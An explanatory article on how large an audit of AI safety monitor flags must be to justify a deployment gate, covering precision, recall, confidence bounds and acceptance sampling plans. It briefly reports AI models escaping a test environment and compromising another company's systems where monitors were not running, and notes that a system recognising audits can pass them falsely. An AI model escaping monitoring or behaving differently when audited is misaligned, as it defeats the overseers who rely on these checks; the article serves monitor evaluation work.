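# How large an audit of AI safety monitor flags must be to justify a deployment gate

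## What an audit of a monitor has to show

A safety monitor is an automated system, usually an AI model, that reads records of another AI system's activity and flags those that look dangerous or misaligned. AI developers run monitors on their own agents, which are AI systems that write code, run experiments and operate other software with little supervision. When a decision depends on the monitor, such as whether to give an agent wider access, somebody has to audit it by checking a sample of its output against the truth. How large the audit must be depends on what it has to show.

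### From transcript to flag to review

A transcript is the log of what an agent did on a task. The monitor reads it and either flags it as suspicious or lets it pass. Human reviewers then examine flagged activity, judge whether it is concerning and decide what to do about it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a summary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes this process as "offline" because the agent has already acted by the time anyone looks. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports one or two flags per thousand transcripts at Anthropic, where people read about 50 transcripts a week.

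A pipeline like this can lose a dangerous transcript before the monitor runs on it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. Yet when OpenAI's internal models broke out of a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the monitors had not been running on the tests involved. The pipeline can also lose a transcript after the monitor flags it, because later filters may discard the flag before a person reads it. So anyone who quotes a performance figure for a monitor has to say which traffic the figure covers and at which stage a transcript counts as flagged.

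A deployment gate is a rule that a model may be deployed, or deployed more widely, only if its developer can show that a stated condition holds. Developers' safety policies already contain similar rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to stop deployment if dangerous capabilities appear before the matching safeguards are in place. Here, the condition for wider use of an agent is that its monitor catches enough of the bad behaviour without overwhelming reviewers with false alarms.

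### Four kinds of transcript

Take an invented developer whose agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts in a month, all of which the monitor reads. It flags 2,000 of them. Of those, 1,800 are real cases, meaning that they do contain the behaviour the monitor is looking for. Another 200 real cases go by without a flag. These numbers fill in the whole table:

| | Real case | Not a real case | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
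| Flagged | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are real cases. In the top row, this is 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags. In the left-hand column, this is also 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. The two figures are equal only because the example has as many false flags as missed cases. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, while low recall leaves dangerous behaviour undiscovered.

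Prevalence is the share of transcripts in a group that are real cases. It is 0.2% over the whole month (2,000 in 1,000,000), 90% among the flags, and about 0.02% among the unflagged transcripts. Prevalence among the flags is the same as precision.

Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly, is a poor measure of a monitor when real cases are this rare. The monitor here has an accuracy of 99.96%, but one that never flags anything would still reach 99.8%, because it would be right about all 998,000 harmless transcripts and wrong about only the 2,000 real cases. A monitor that flags 2,000 transcripts, half of them wrongly, and misses half of the real cases also makes 2,000 errors, so its accuracy is also 99.8%, even though it catches 1,000 real cases and the other catches none.

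Rarity also makes precision fragile. The monitor in the example wrongly flags 200 of the 998,000 harmless transcripts, a false-flag rate of 0.02%. Suppose the rate were 0.1%, still only one harmless transcript in a thousand. There would be 998 false flags beside the 1,800 real ones, and precision would fall to 64% with recall unchanged. In general, if *p* is prevalence, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-flag rate, then

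precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, even a very small *f* can make up most of the denominator. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) derives the same relation for selecting acceptable AI models from a mostly flawed pool. In one example, the pool contains 10 good models and 1,000 flawed ones. For 99% of the released models to be good, a good model has to be roughly 10,000 times as likely to pass the gate as a flawed one.

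A precision figure therefore does not carry over from one body of traffic to another. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) gives a small real example. The researchers checked all 50 tasks in an AI benchmark by hand, found 25 of them faulty, and compared several automated checkers with their own verdicts. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, 23 of them correctly, and missed 2 faulty ones, which gave it a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. Those figures are respectable when half of the tasks are faulty. But GPT-5 also flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks, and a monitor with the same recall and false-positive rate, run over the invented month, would flag about 480,000 transcripts with a precision of roughly 0.4%.

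The 50-task table was possible because people could read everything. Nobody can read a million transcripts a month, and some searches are far bigger. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the company flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review in its search for models that had reached the open internet. A first sweep like that is deliberately broad and leaves the sorting to later stages, so precision and recall depend on the stage at which they are measured. Suppose a filter in the invented pipeline discards 300 of the 2,000 flags, and half of the discarded ones are real cases. Precision rises from 90% to 97%, but recall drops to 82.5%. A developer who reported precision after the filter and recall before it would be claiming a combination that the pipeline doesn't achieve at either stage.

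### The claim behind the gate

The gate in the example requires 95% confidence that precision exceeds 80%, and 95% confidence that recall does too. That is a much stronger requirement than precision and recall above 80% in a sample.

Suppose an auditor picks 20 flags at random and finds that 17 (85%) are real cases. A monitor whose true precision is exactly 80% would produce a result at least that good about 41% of the time, and one whose true precision is only 70% would do so about 11% of the time. The 85% is therefore rather weak evidence about the other 1,980 flags.

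From the sample, the auditor computes a lower confidence bound, using a method that overshoots the true proportion at most 5% of the time. The gate opens only if this bound is above 80%. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this form of rule in *READY or Not* to qualify AI agents for business tasks, and they state that a point estimate above the target "is not sufficient". They also freeze the system before looking at the test results and require fresh cases after any change. Both rules make sense for a monitor too, because a developer who adjusts it to correct the errors in one sample can no longer use that sample as evidence about the adjusted version.

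A gate of this kind can wrongly open for a monitor below the threshold (a false pass) or wrongly stay shut for one that is good enough (a false fail). The confidence level limits false passes. At 95%, a monitor whose true precision is 80% or lower passes the precision audit at most 5% of the time. The risk is greatest when the monitor's precision is exactly at the threshold and shrinks quickly as precision falls below it. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) reports calculations for an AI system audited on 400 cases, in which the chance of a false pass was 0.2% when the true failure rate was 6%, somewhat above the tolerance, and practically zero when the rate was 8%.

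Those figures assume that the system cannot tell the audit from ordinary work. For a system that always recognised the audit, the chance of a false pass at the 6% failure rate rose to 74%. The guarantee accounts for bad luck in drawing the sample, but it does not hold if the sample is unlike the traffic the claim is about.

The probability that a monitor which passes the audit is good depends on how many bad monitors are audited, a point Pollanen makes about release gates in general. It can therefore be lower than 95% even when the audit uses 95% confidence. Suppose 90 of 100 monitors are exactly at the 80% threshold and the other 10 are good enough to pass nine times out of ten. On average, 9 good monitors pass, along with up to 4.5 of the others, so up to a third of the passes are false.

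### What to fix before choosing a sample size

A limit on false passes does not determine how many transcripts to check. If the developer has set only the threshold and the confidence level, it could read no transcripts and open the gate at random one time in twenty. A bad monitor would then pass 5% of the time, which the rule allows. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (2026), a finance paper about when to start trading on a signal, points out this lottery and rules it out by requiring that a good candidate pass more often than a bad one is allowed to, so that the decision has to depend on evidence.

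Choosing a sample size therefore requires four inputs. In the example, the threshold is 80% and the confidence level is 95%. The developer expects the monitor's true performance to be 90% and will tolerate a 10% chance of a false fail. The auditor must check enough transcripts that a monitor at 90% passes at least nine times in ten, while a monitor at 80% passes at most one time in twenty.

The required sample size depends on all four. If a developer expected 82% instead of 90%, the audit would have to resolve a gap of two percentage points instead of ten, which would take a much larger sample. A smaller sample would be enough if the developer could accept failing a good monitor half the time.

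Unlike the others, the expected performance is a guess about what the audit is meant to measure. A wrong guess does not make the gate less safe. If the monitor's true precision is 85%, the limit on false passes still holds, and the monitor is just more likely to fail the audit. For the same reason, a failed audit does not prove that a monitor is bad. Chatrath and colleagues allow such a result to be recorded as "insufficient evidence", which is often a fairer description.

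### Two claims, two samples

Precision concerns flagged transcripts only. An auditor can draw a random sample from the 2,000 flags, have people judge each one, and never open an unflagged transcript. (People make mistakes too, but for now their verdicts can stand as the truth.)

Auditing flags cannot establish recall in the same way, however many the auditor reads. Recall is the share of all real cases that the monitor caught, so it also depends on the cases the monitor missed, which are among the 998,000 transcripts it didn't flag. Suppose the monitor had missed 1,800 real cases instead of 200. An auditor who read all 2,000 flags would still find 1,800 real cases, but recall would be 50%.

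With 1,800 real cases caught, recall is exactly 80% when the monitor has missed 450. To test the recall claim, an auditor must therefore determine whether the unflagged traffic contains fewer than 450 real cases, about one in 2,200 transcripts. The true number in the example is 200, or one in 4,990. It is hard to distinguish 200 from 450 by random sampling, because a sample of 100 unflagged transcripts will contain no real cases about 98% of the time if there are 200 and about 96% of the time if there are 450.

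Testing a monitor against a list of known cases can overstate its recall, because the list omits cases that nobody noticed. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI objects that this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. The same problem arises outside safety monitoring. In *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), reviewers checked an AI agent's list of findings about scholars' work. This review could not show what the agent had missed, so the researchers tested discovery separately by comparing the agent's search for scholars' online profiles with human searches. They measured recall against the pooled results, which excluded any profile that every search had missed, so this measure can also overstate recall.

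The gate opens only if the monitor passes both audits, so a monitor with poor recall still gets through at most 5% of the time, however good its precision. But requiring both audits makes false fails more likely. If each audit passes the example's monitor 90% of the time and the samples are independent, the monitor passes both only 81% of the time. A developer that wants a 90% chance of passing both has to plan each audit for a pass rate of about 95%.

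## Confidence bounds from a random sample of flags

In an audit of precision, a computer should pick the *n* flags for review at random, so that each of the 2,000 flags has the same chance of selection. If reviewers instead judge the flags that look most urgent, the share of real cases they find may be far from the monitor's precision, and no formula can correct the error.

Let *x* be the number of correct flags in the sample and p̂ ("p-hat") the observed share, *x*/*n*. Here *p* stands for precision. If the sample is a small part of all the flags, each draw is correct with probability *p*, and *x* follows the binomial distribution:

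P(*x* correct) = C(*n*, *x*) *p*^*x* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *x*),

where C(*n*, *x*) is the number of ways to choose *x* flags out of *n*. Over repeated samples, p̂ averages out at *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a monitor with 90% precision and a sample of 110 flags, that is about 2.9 percentage points.

The gate depends only on whether precision is high enough, so the auditor needs only a lower bound and can put all of the permitted 5% error on one side. On the normal curve, that gives *z* = 1.645, compared with 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. Statistical software often prints two-sided intervals, and the lower end of a two-sided 95% interval is a 97.5% bound.

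### Three lower bounds

The Wald bound is the one in most introductory textbooks. It treats p̂ as normally distributed and uses p̂ itself to estimate the standard deviation:

L = p̂ − *z* √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n*).

If 100 of 110 flags are correct, p̂ is 90.9% and its estimated standard deviation is 2.74 points. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations, or 4.5 points, gives a lower bound of 86.4%.

The Wilson bound goes back to Wilson (1927), in *Probable Inference, the Law of Succession, and Statistical Inference*. It also relies on the normal curve, but takes the standard deviation from the candidate value of *p* instead of from p̂. The bound is the value of *p* that lies exactly *z* of its own standard deviations below the observed share:

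(p̂ − *p*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = *z*.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, and its smaller root is

L = [p̂ + *z*²/2*n* − *z* √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

Clopper and Pearson (1934), in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits*, used the binomial distribution itself, which is why statisticians call their method exact. In its one-sided form, L is the precision at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a probability of exactly 5%:

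Σ C(*n*, *k*) L^*k* (1 − L)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.05, summing over *k* from *x* to *n*.

This equation usually has no closed-form solution, but a spreadsheet can calculate L as the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* and *n* − *x* + 1.

| Correct flags | Observed share | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 of 110 | 90.9% | 86.4% | 85.4% | 85.1% |
| 19 of 20 | 95.0% | 87.0% | 80.4% | 78.4% |
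| 20 of 20 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 88.1% | 86.1% |

With 110 flags, the three methods give nearly the same bound, and all of them open the 80% gate. When 19 of 20 flags are correct, the exact bound keeps the gate closed, but the other two methods open it.

The Wald bound fails in the last row. When every flag in the sample is correct, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the estimated standard deviation is zero and the bound is 100%. But a monitor with 95% precision gets 20 out of 20 about 36% of the time, so 20 correct flags don't prove that the other 1,980 are all correct. A sample of one correct flag would also give a bound of 100%, which would pass any gate that used the Wald bound.

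### How often the bounds hold

Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the true value. For a given sample size *n* and true proportion *p*, it can be calculated without simulation by adding up the binomial probabilities of the results from 0 to *n* whose intervals contain *p*. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) does this for the two-sided Wald interval and a range of alternatives, using finely spaced values of *p* and different sample sizes.

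The Wald interval is erratic even in samples that textbooks treat as large. With 100 sampled flags, the 95% interval contains the true error rate 95.2% of the time when that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time when it is 10.7%. The method treats correct and incorrect flags symmetrically, so the same drop occurs between precisions of 89.4% and 89.3%. Coverage drops abruptly because the number of errors in a sample must be a whole number. A sample with 6 errors gives an interval that ends at 10.65%, which includes a true error rate of 10.6% but not 10.7%. Such samples occur about 4% of the time at these rates, so coverage falls by about 4 percentage points.

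A larger sample doesn't always improve coverage. At an error rate of 20%, the gate's threshold, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 94.6% with 30 observations and 92.8% with 98. At an error rate of 0.5%, coverage fell from 94.5% to 79.2% when the sample grew from 591 to 592.

The Wilson interval's coverage also fluctuates, but much less. Brown and colleagues calculated that when at least five errors are expected, the lowest coverage in very large samples approaches 93.6% for Wilson and 87.0% for Wald. They recommended the Wilson interval among others and called Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is often well above 95%.

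Those results are for two-sided intervals, which can have the right overall coverage even when the error rate on the side that matters to a gate is too high. An interval that misses on the low side 1% of the time and on the high side 4% of the time still has 95% coverage. In their reply to published comments on the paper, Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the errors of their recommended methods cancel in this way, and that one-sided use may call for a further requirement.

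In *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, Liu and Kott calculated the coverage of 95% lower bounds from samples of 30, for true proportions from 0.1% to 99.9% in steps of 0.1 points. At high proportions, the Wald bound tended to be too high, while the Wilson bound tended to be too low, though less strongly. The Clopper-Pearson bound never had coverage below 95%. Its coverage was 100% for true proportions of 90.5% and above, because 90.5% is the highest bound it can produce with 30 observations.

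AI researchers have had the same problem with small test sets. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations of language models to check the intervals that researchers usually report. These intervals rest on the central limit theorem (CLT) and, for right-or-wrong answers, amount to the Wald interval. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each accuracy at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

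Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the observed data, also fell short. If all 20 flags in a sample are correct, every resample also contains 20 correct flags, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead, and consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide.

### Which bound suits a gate

An average over all possible accuracies is a sensible test of error bars on a benchmark score. A gate has a stricter job, because it comes with a promise that false passes will stay within 5%. The test of that promise is a monitor with a precision of exactly 80%, whose chances of passing are:

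| Flags checked | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 11 | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
| 20 | 6.9% | 6.9% | 1.2% |
| 30 | 12.3% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 50 | 10.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The Wald bound violates the guarantee at all of these sizes. The Wilson bound violates it at 11 and 20. It matches the exact bound at the sizes in the table from 30 upwards, but not at every size in that range. With 98 flags, the Wilson bound lets a monitor pass with 13 errors, which makes the chance of a false pass 5.7%, while the exact bound allows only 12 errors. With 100 flags, both methods allow 13 errors and meet the guarantee.

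Krishnamoorthy and Peng's *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion* compares the one-sided tests that correspond to the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson bounds. In their calculations, the Wilson test's false-pass rate was never lower than the Clopper-Pearson test's, and the two rates were identical whenever the Wilson rate was within 5%. So the Wilson bound makes a gate easier to pass only at sample sizes where its false-pass rate exceeds the 5% limit. They also found that both tests need the same sample size to reach a given chance of passing if the Wilson test must also keep its false-pass rate within 5%.

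The exact bound is therefore the better choice for a gate. Statisticians who commented on the paper by Brown and colleagues defended guaranteed coverage on similar grounds. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%", and Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating too much coverage as being as bad as too little. A developer that wants to deploy its model also benefits from a higher bound, so it helps to use a method whose errors cannot favour the developer.

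The argument for the Wilson bound is that a guarantee this strict may be false precision. Brown and colleagues replied to their critics that most statistical models are only approximately true, so "95%" can reasonably mean "about 95%". If reviewers sometimes misjudge flags, the resulting errors are larger than the gap between 5% and 5.7%. But Brown and colleagues granted that the binomial model sometimes holds very precisely, and drawing the sample by computer is one way to make it hold. The Wilson bound still suits a monthly report that tracks precision without triggering any decision, because in such a report an unnecessarily low bound is misleading too.

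Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that the exact one-sided bound is further from the true value than the best approximate bounds, by about 1/(2*n*) on average. That is 2.5 percentage points with 20 flags and less than half a point with 110. Thulin left the one-sided Wilson bound out of this comparison because it performed poorly. Thulin also noted that some regulators require exact intervals.

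A gate could instead use a Bayesian bound. If every precision between 0 and 100% was equally likely before the audit, then after 20 correct flags out of 20 there is a 95% probability that precision exceeds 86.7%. People often mistake a confidence bound for this kind of probability. The Bayesian bound depends on the starting assumption, and a developer confident in its monitor could choose a more favourable one. If a gate uses a Bayesian bound, someone other than the developer should fix that assumption in advance.

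### Audits that find no errors

When every flag in the sample is correct, the sum in the Clopper-Pearson equation has only one term, and L^*n* = 0.05. The bound is therefore the *n*th root of 0.05, which for 20 flags is 86.1%. Turning the equation round gives the smallest sample that can pass a given threshold *t*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*t*), rounded up.

For the 80% gate this is 13.4, so the auditor needs 14 flags. A monitor that is right on exactly 80% of its flags would get 13 in a row right 5.5% of the time, which is just over the 5% limit, and 14 in a row right 4.4% of the time.

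| Threshold | Correct flags needed, with no errors | Rule of three | Precision that gives a 90% chance of passing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 14 | 15 | 99.3% |
| 90% | 29 | 30 | 99.6% |
| 95% | 59 | 60 | 99.8% |
| 99% | 299 | 300 | 99.96% |

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for thresholds near 100% the logarithm of *t* is close to −(1 − *t*), so *n* is roughly 3/(1 − *t*). Equivalently, if *n* flags contain no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule also applies to a random sample of unflagged transcripts that contains no missed cases, although a useful bound on recall requires far more than 14 transcripts.

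An audit of 14 flags takes little work, but a good monitor will usually fail it. The example monitor, which has 90% precision, gets 14 in a row right only 23% of the time. It would need 99.3% precision to pass nine times in ten. These bounds also assume a sample size fixed in advance. If a developer finds an error at the tenth flag and keeps sampling until the numbers improve, the repeated looks at the data raise the risk of a false pass.

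### Thresholds close to the true precision

A larger sample can tolerate some errors. How large it must be depends mainly on the gap between the observed share and the threshold. In the Wilson calculation, the observed share has to lie at least 1.645 standard deviations above *t*, so

*n* ≈ 2.71 *t*(1 − *t*) / (p̂ − *t*)².

The gap enters as a square, so the sample grows very quickly as the gap closes. Take a sample in which exactly 90% of the flags are correct. The exact bound clears the threshold at roughly these sizes, counting in tens:

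| Threshold | Gap to 90% | Flags to check |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 70% | 20 points | 20 |
| 80% | 10 points | 50 |
| 85% | 5 points | 150 |
| 88% | 2 points | 750 |
| 89% | 1 point | 2,700 |

Raising the threshold from 80% to 85% triples the number of flags to review, and raising it from 85% to 89% multiplies that number by 18. A developer should know this before agreeing to a gate with a threshold just below the monitor's expected precision.

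These figures are also too small for planning, because a monitor with a true precision of 90% will sometimes have fewer than 90% of its sampled flags correct. With 50 flags, it passes the 80% gate about 62% of the time. The developer wants a 90% chance of passing, which requires a plan that limits both false passes and false fails.

### When the sample is a large share of the flags

The last row of the table calls for 2,700 flags, but the monitor produced only 2,000. An auditor who read all 2,000 would know their precision without sampling error, so the binomial calculation must overstate the requirement. It treats each draw as independent, as though the auditor put every flag back before drawing the next. Auditors don't check the same flag twice, so each one they read reduces the number still unknown.

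The hypergeometric distribution describes sampling of this kind. If *D* of the *N* flags are false, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is

C(*N* − *D*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*).

Suppose one flag type has only 40 flags in the month. If its precision is 80% or lower, at least 8 of them are false. With exactly 8 false flags, a random sample of 12 has a 4.0% chance of containing none of them, so 12 flags are enough if all are correct, while the binomial formula requires 14. If there were only 20 flags in the month, a sample of 10 correct flags would be enough.

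For larger samples, a correction to the standard deviation gives a good approximation. The auditor multiplies it by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), which turns a binomial sample size *n*₀ into

*n* = *n*₀ / (1 + (*n*₀ − 1)/*N*).

With 2,000 flags in total, the required sample of 750 in the table falls to about 550, and the 2,700 falls to about 1,150. The sample of 50 for the 80% gate hardly changes. Liu and Kott note that the binomial distribution is a good approximation when the population is much larger than the sample. Using it when the sample is a large share of the flags makes the bound more conservative than necessary.

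The finite-population correction is valid only for a claim about those 2,000 flags. A deployment gate usually concerns the monitor's future behavior, and the month's flags are themselves a sample of the flags it could produce. Suppose the auditor reads all 2,000 and finds 1,800 correct. Precision for the month is exactly 90%. For precision on future traffic of the same kind, the exact 95% lower bound is 88.8%, assuming the month's flags are independent draws from that traffic. A developer that applies the correction to a claim about future use will check too few flags.

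## Pass-or-fail plans from industrial acceptance sampling

For about a century, factories have used audits that limit both false passes and false fails. A buyer who receives a delivery, or lot, of 2,000 lamps may not want to test them all. The buyer can instead test *n* lamps chosen at random and accept the lot if no more than *c* are defective. The pair (*n*, *c*) is a sampling plan, and the practice is called acceptance sampling. For a monitor, the month's 2,000 flags are the lot and a wrong flag is a defect.

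A sampling plan leads to a decision and need not produce an estimate. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, Dodge and Romig (1941) explained that their inspectors used the number of defects only to decide whether to accept the lot, sample further or inspect every piece, not to estimate the lot's quality.

The operating characteristic curve, or OC curve, gives a plan's chance of passing a lot for every possible share of defects. If the lot is large and a share *q* of it is defective, the chance is

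P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *q*^*k* (1 − *q*)^(*n* − *k*), summing over *k* from 0 to *c*.

*Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives the curve for a plan that samples 52 pieces and passes the lot if at most 3 are defective. A lot with 1% defects passes 99.8% of the time, one with 5% passes 74% of the time, and one with 10% passes 22% of the time. A larger sample makes the curve steeper, but only a full inspection achieves the ideal curve, a step where every good lot passes and every bad lot fails.

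To choose a plan, the buyer and seller fix two points on the curve. One is a bad quality level that should rarely pass, and the chance that it does is the consumer's risk. The other is a good quality level that should usually pass, and the chance that it fails is the producer's risk. These risks correspond to the gate's false passes and false fails. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* gives 5% as the standard producer's risk and 10% as the standard consumer's risk. The gate in the example reverses these, allowing 5% false passes and 10% false fails. Using the standard risks instead would barely change the sample size, but it would double the chance that a monitor at the threshold passes.

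### From Bell Telephone to the current standards

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed their tables at Bell Telephone Laboratories, where limits on the consumer's risk for individual lots date from 1924. They published the approach in *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (1929). The US military adopted acceptance sampling during the Second World War to test bullets, because test-firing every bullet would have left none to use.

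NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* traces the military standard MIL-STD-105A, issued in 1950, to work by the Army, the Navy and a research group at Columbia University. The American National Standards Institute adopted a later version as Z1.4 in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted it with minor changes as ISO 2859 in 1974. The military issued its last version, MIL-STD-105E, in 1989 and cancelled it in 1995.

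Its two civilian descendants are still in use. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the third edition of ISO 2859-1 and replaced the 1999 edition in January 2026. The professional society ASQ (2018) lists Z1.4-2003, reaffirmed in 2018, as the current edition of the US standard. Vandenbemden's *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (2026) reports plans to revise Z1.4 in line with the ISO changes. The new ISO edition explains how to calculate a plan's OC curve and no longer prints one for each plan. For a deployment gate, that calculation is more useful than the tables.

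### Designing the precision plan

The gate in the example should pass a monitor with 20% wrong flags at most 5% of the time, and one with 10% wrong flags at least 90% of the time.

The normal approximation gives a first guess at the sample size. The largest share of wrong flags that still passes has to be 1.645 standard deviations below 20% and 1.282 standard deviations above 10%. With *n* flags, the standard deviation is 0.4/√*n* at 20% and 0.3/√*n* at 10%, so the two conditions meet when

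√*n* = (1.645 × 0.4 + 1.282 × 0.3) / 0.1 = 10.4.

Squaring gives 109 flags, or about 110.

The number of wrong flags must be whole, so the exact answer is slightly different. With 110 flags, allowing 15 errors gives a 5.6% chance of a false pass, which is over the limit. Allowing 14 keeps false passes within 5%, but then the example monitor passes only 87% of the time. To find a plan that satisfies both conditions, the auditor can take each possible *c*, find the smallest *n* that keeps false passes within 5%, and calculate how often the example monitor would pass:

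| Wrong flags allowed (*c*) | Flags to check (*n*) | Passes at 80% precision | Passes at 90% precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 14 | 4.4% | 22.9% |
| 1 | 22 | 4.8% | 33.9% |
| 5 | 50 | 4.8% | 61.6% |
| 10 | 82 | 4.6% | 80.6% |
| 14 | 106 | 4.7% | 89.3% |
| 15 | 112 | 4.7% | 90.8% |
| 19 | 135 | 4.9% | 95.2% |

The smallest plan that meets both conditions audits 112 flags and allows at most 15 to be wrong. To pass, the monitor needs at least 97 correct flags, an observed precision of 86.6%. Ninety-seven is also the lowest number of correct flags out of 112 for which the exact 95% lower bound is above 80%, so the plan and the bound always lead to the same decision.

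The monitor must also pass a recall audit, so the developer has to plan each audit for a pass rate of about 95%. For precision, that means auditing 135 flags and passing the monitor if at most 19 are wrong (last row).

For a claim about this month's 2,000 flags alone, the finite-population correction would make little difference to a sample of 112.

### Why the smallest sample can cost more

All the plans in the table meet the limit on false passes. They differ in how they treat better monitors, as their OC curves show:

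| True precision | 14 flags, none wrong | 50 flags, up to 5 wrong | 112 flags, up to 15 wrong |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 4.4% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 85% | 10.3% | 21.9% | 37.6% |
| 90% | 22.9% | 61.6% | 90.8% |
| 95% | 48.8% | 96.2% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 86.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The zero-error plan, which audits 14 flags, fails even a monitor with 95% precision about half the time. It is no stricter at the threshold than the other plans, and it is more likely than the 112-flag plan to pass a monitor with 75% precision. It is still attractive because it needs few flags and because "no errors found" sounds strict.

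Allowing no defects can also create more work. Dodge and Romig assumed that inspectors would examine the rest of any lot that failed, and they chose the plan with the fewest pieces inspected on average. In one of their examples, lots of 1,000 pieces normally had 0.45% defects, and lots with 3% defects were to pass no more than 10% of the time. A plan that allowed no defects needed a sample of 75, but it rejected 29% of ordinary lots, so inspectors had to examine an average of 340 pieces per lot. Allowing two defects raised the sample to 170 but lowered the average to 205.

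The effect is larger for the example monitor. If the developer responds to a failed audit by reading all the month's remaining flags, the 14-flag plan requires reading 1,546 flags on average, compared with 286 for the 112-flag plan.

In a factory, full inspection can fix a rejected lot of lamps, because workers can replace the defective ones. Reviewers who read all 2,000 flags can discard the wrong ones, but the monitor will make the same kinds of mistakes next month. If reviewers did this after every failed monthly audit under the 112-flag plan, the average share of wrong flags passed on would stay below 9%, whatever the monitor's precision. That limit would help people who act on the flags, but it is not evidence that the monitor meets the gate.

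### What an AQL promises

Users of the published tables must specify an AQL. AQL stood for "acceptable quality level" until ASQ's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (2003) changed it to "acceptance quality limit". The standards body ASTM (2018) defines the AQL as the worst tolerable process average when a supplier submits a continuing series of lots.

The AQL mainly protects the producer, whose lots will usually pass if their defect rate is no higher than the AQL. Passing an "AQL 1%" plan therefore does not show that a lot contains less than 1% defects. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the text of MIL-STD-105E, cautioned that the AQL alone does not determine the chances of accepting or rejecting an individual lot, and referred users to the OC curve.

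*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives a plan for lots of 151 to 280 items with an AQL of 1%. Ordinary inspection allows one defect in 50 items, and a stricter version, called tightened inspection, allows one in 80. The binomial formula gives these chances of passing:

| Defects in the lot | One defect allowed in 50 | One defect allowed in 80 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| 3% | 55.5% | 30.4% |
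| 5% | 27.9% | 8.6% |
| 9% | 5.3% | 0.5% |

Under ordinary inspection, a lot with 3% defects is more likely to pass than to fail. If the inspector finds one defect in a sample of 50, the lot passes, but the exact 95% upper bound on its defect rate is 9.1%.

A developer who used the gate's limit of 20% wrong flags as the AQL would make the same mistake on a larger scale. A plan that passes a monitor at exactly that limit 95% of the time would allow about 30 wrong flags out of 112, an observed precision of 73%. A monitor with a true precision of 75% would then pass about 70% of the time.

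For a one-off decision, it is safer to choose a plan from the tables by what the Department of Defense called limiting quality, the defect rate that should rarely pass. The user sets this rate and a consumer's risk of 5% or 10%, then looks for a plan that meets both. The precision gate needs this kind of protection, with the limiting quality set at 20% wrong flags.

### Taking a second sample only when needed

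An auditor can judge a clearly good or clearly bad monitor with fewer than 112 flags. Double sampling saves work by starting with a smaller sample and drawing another only if the result is unclear. The auditor fixes all the limits in advance.

In one plan for the example, the auditor first checks 60 flags. The monitor passes if at most 5 are wrong and fails if 11 or more are. If between 6 and 10 are wrong, the auditor checks 60 more, and the monitor passes if at most 16 of the 120 are wrong. A monitor with 80% precision passes 4.3% of the time, and one with 90% precision passes 90.2% of the time, so the plan meets both of the developer's conditions.

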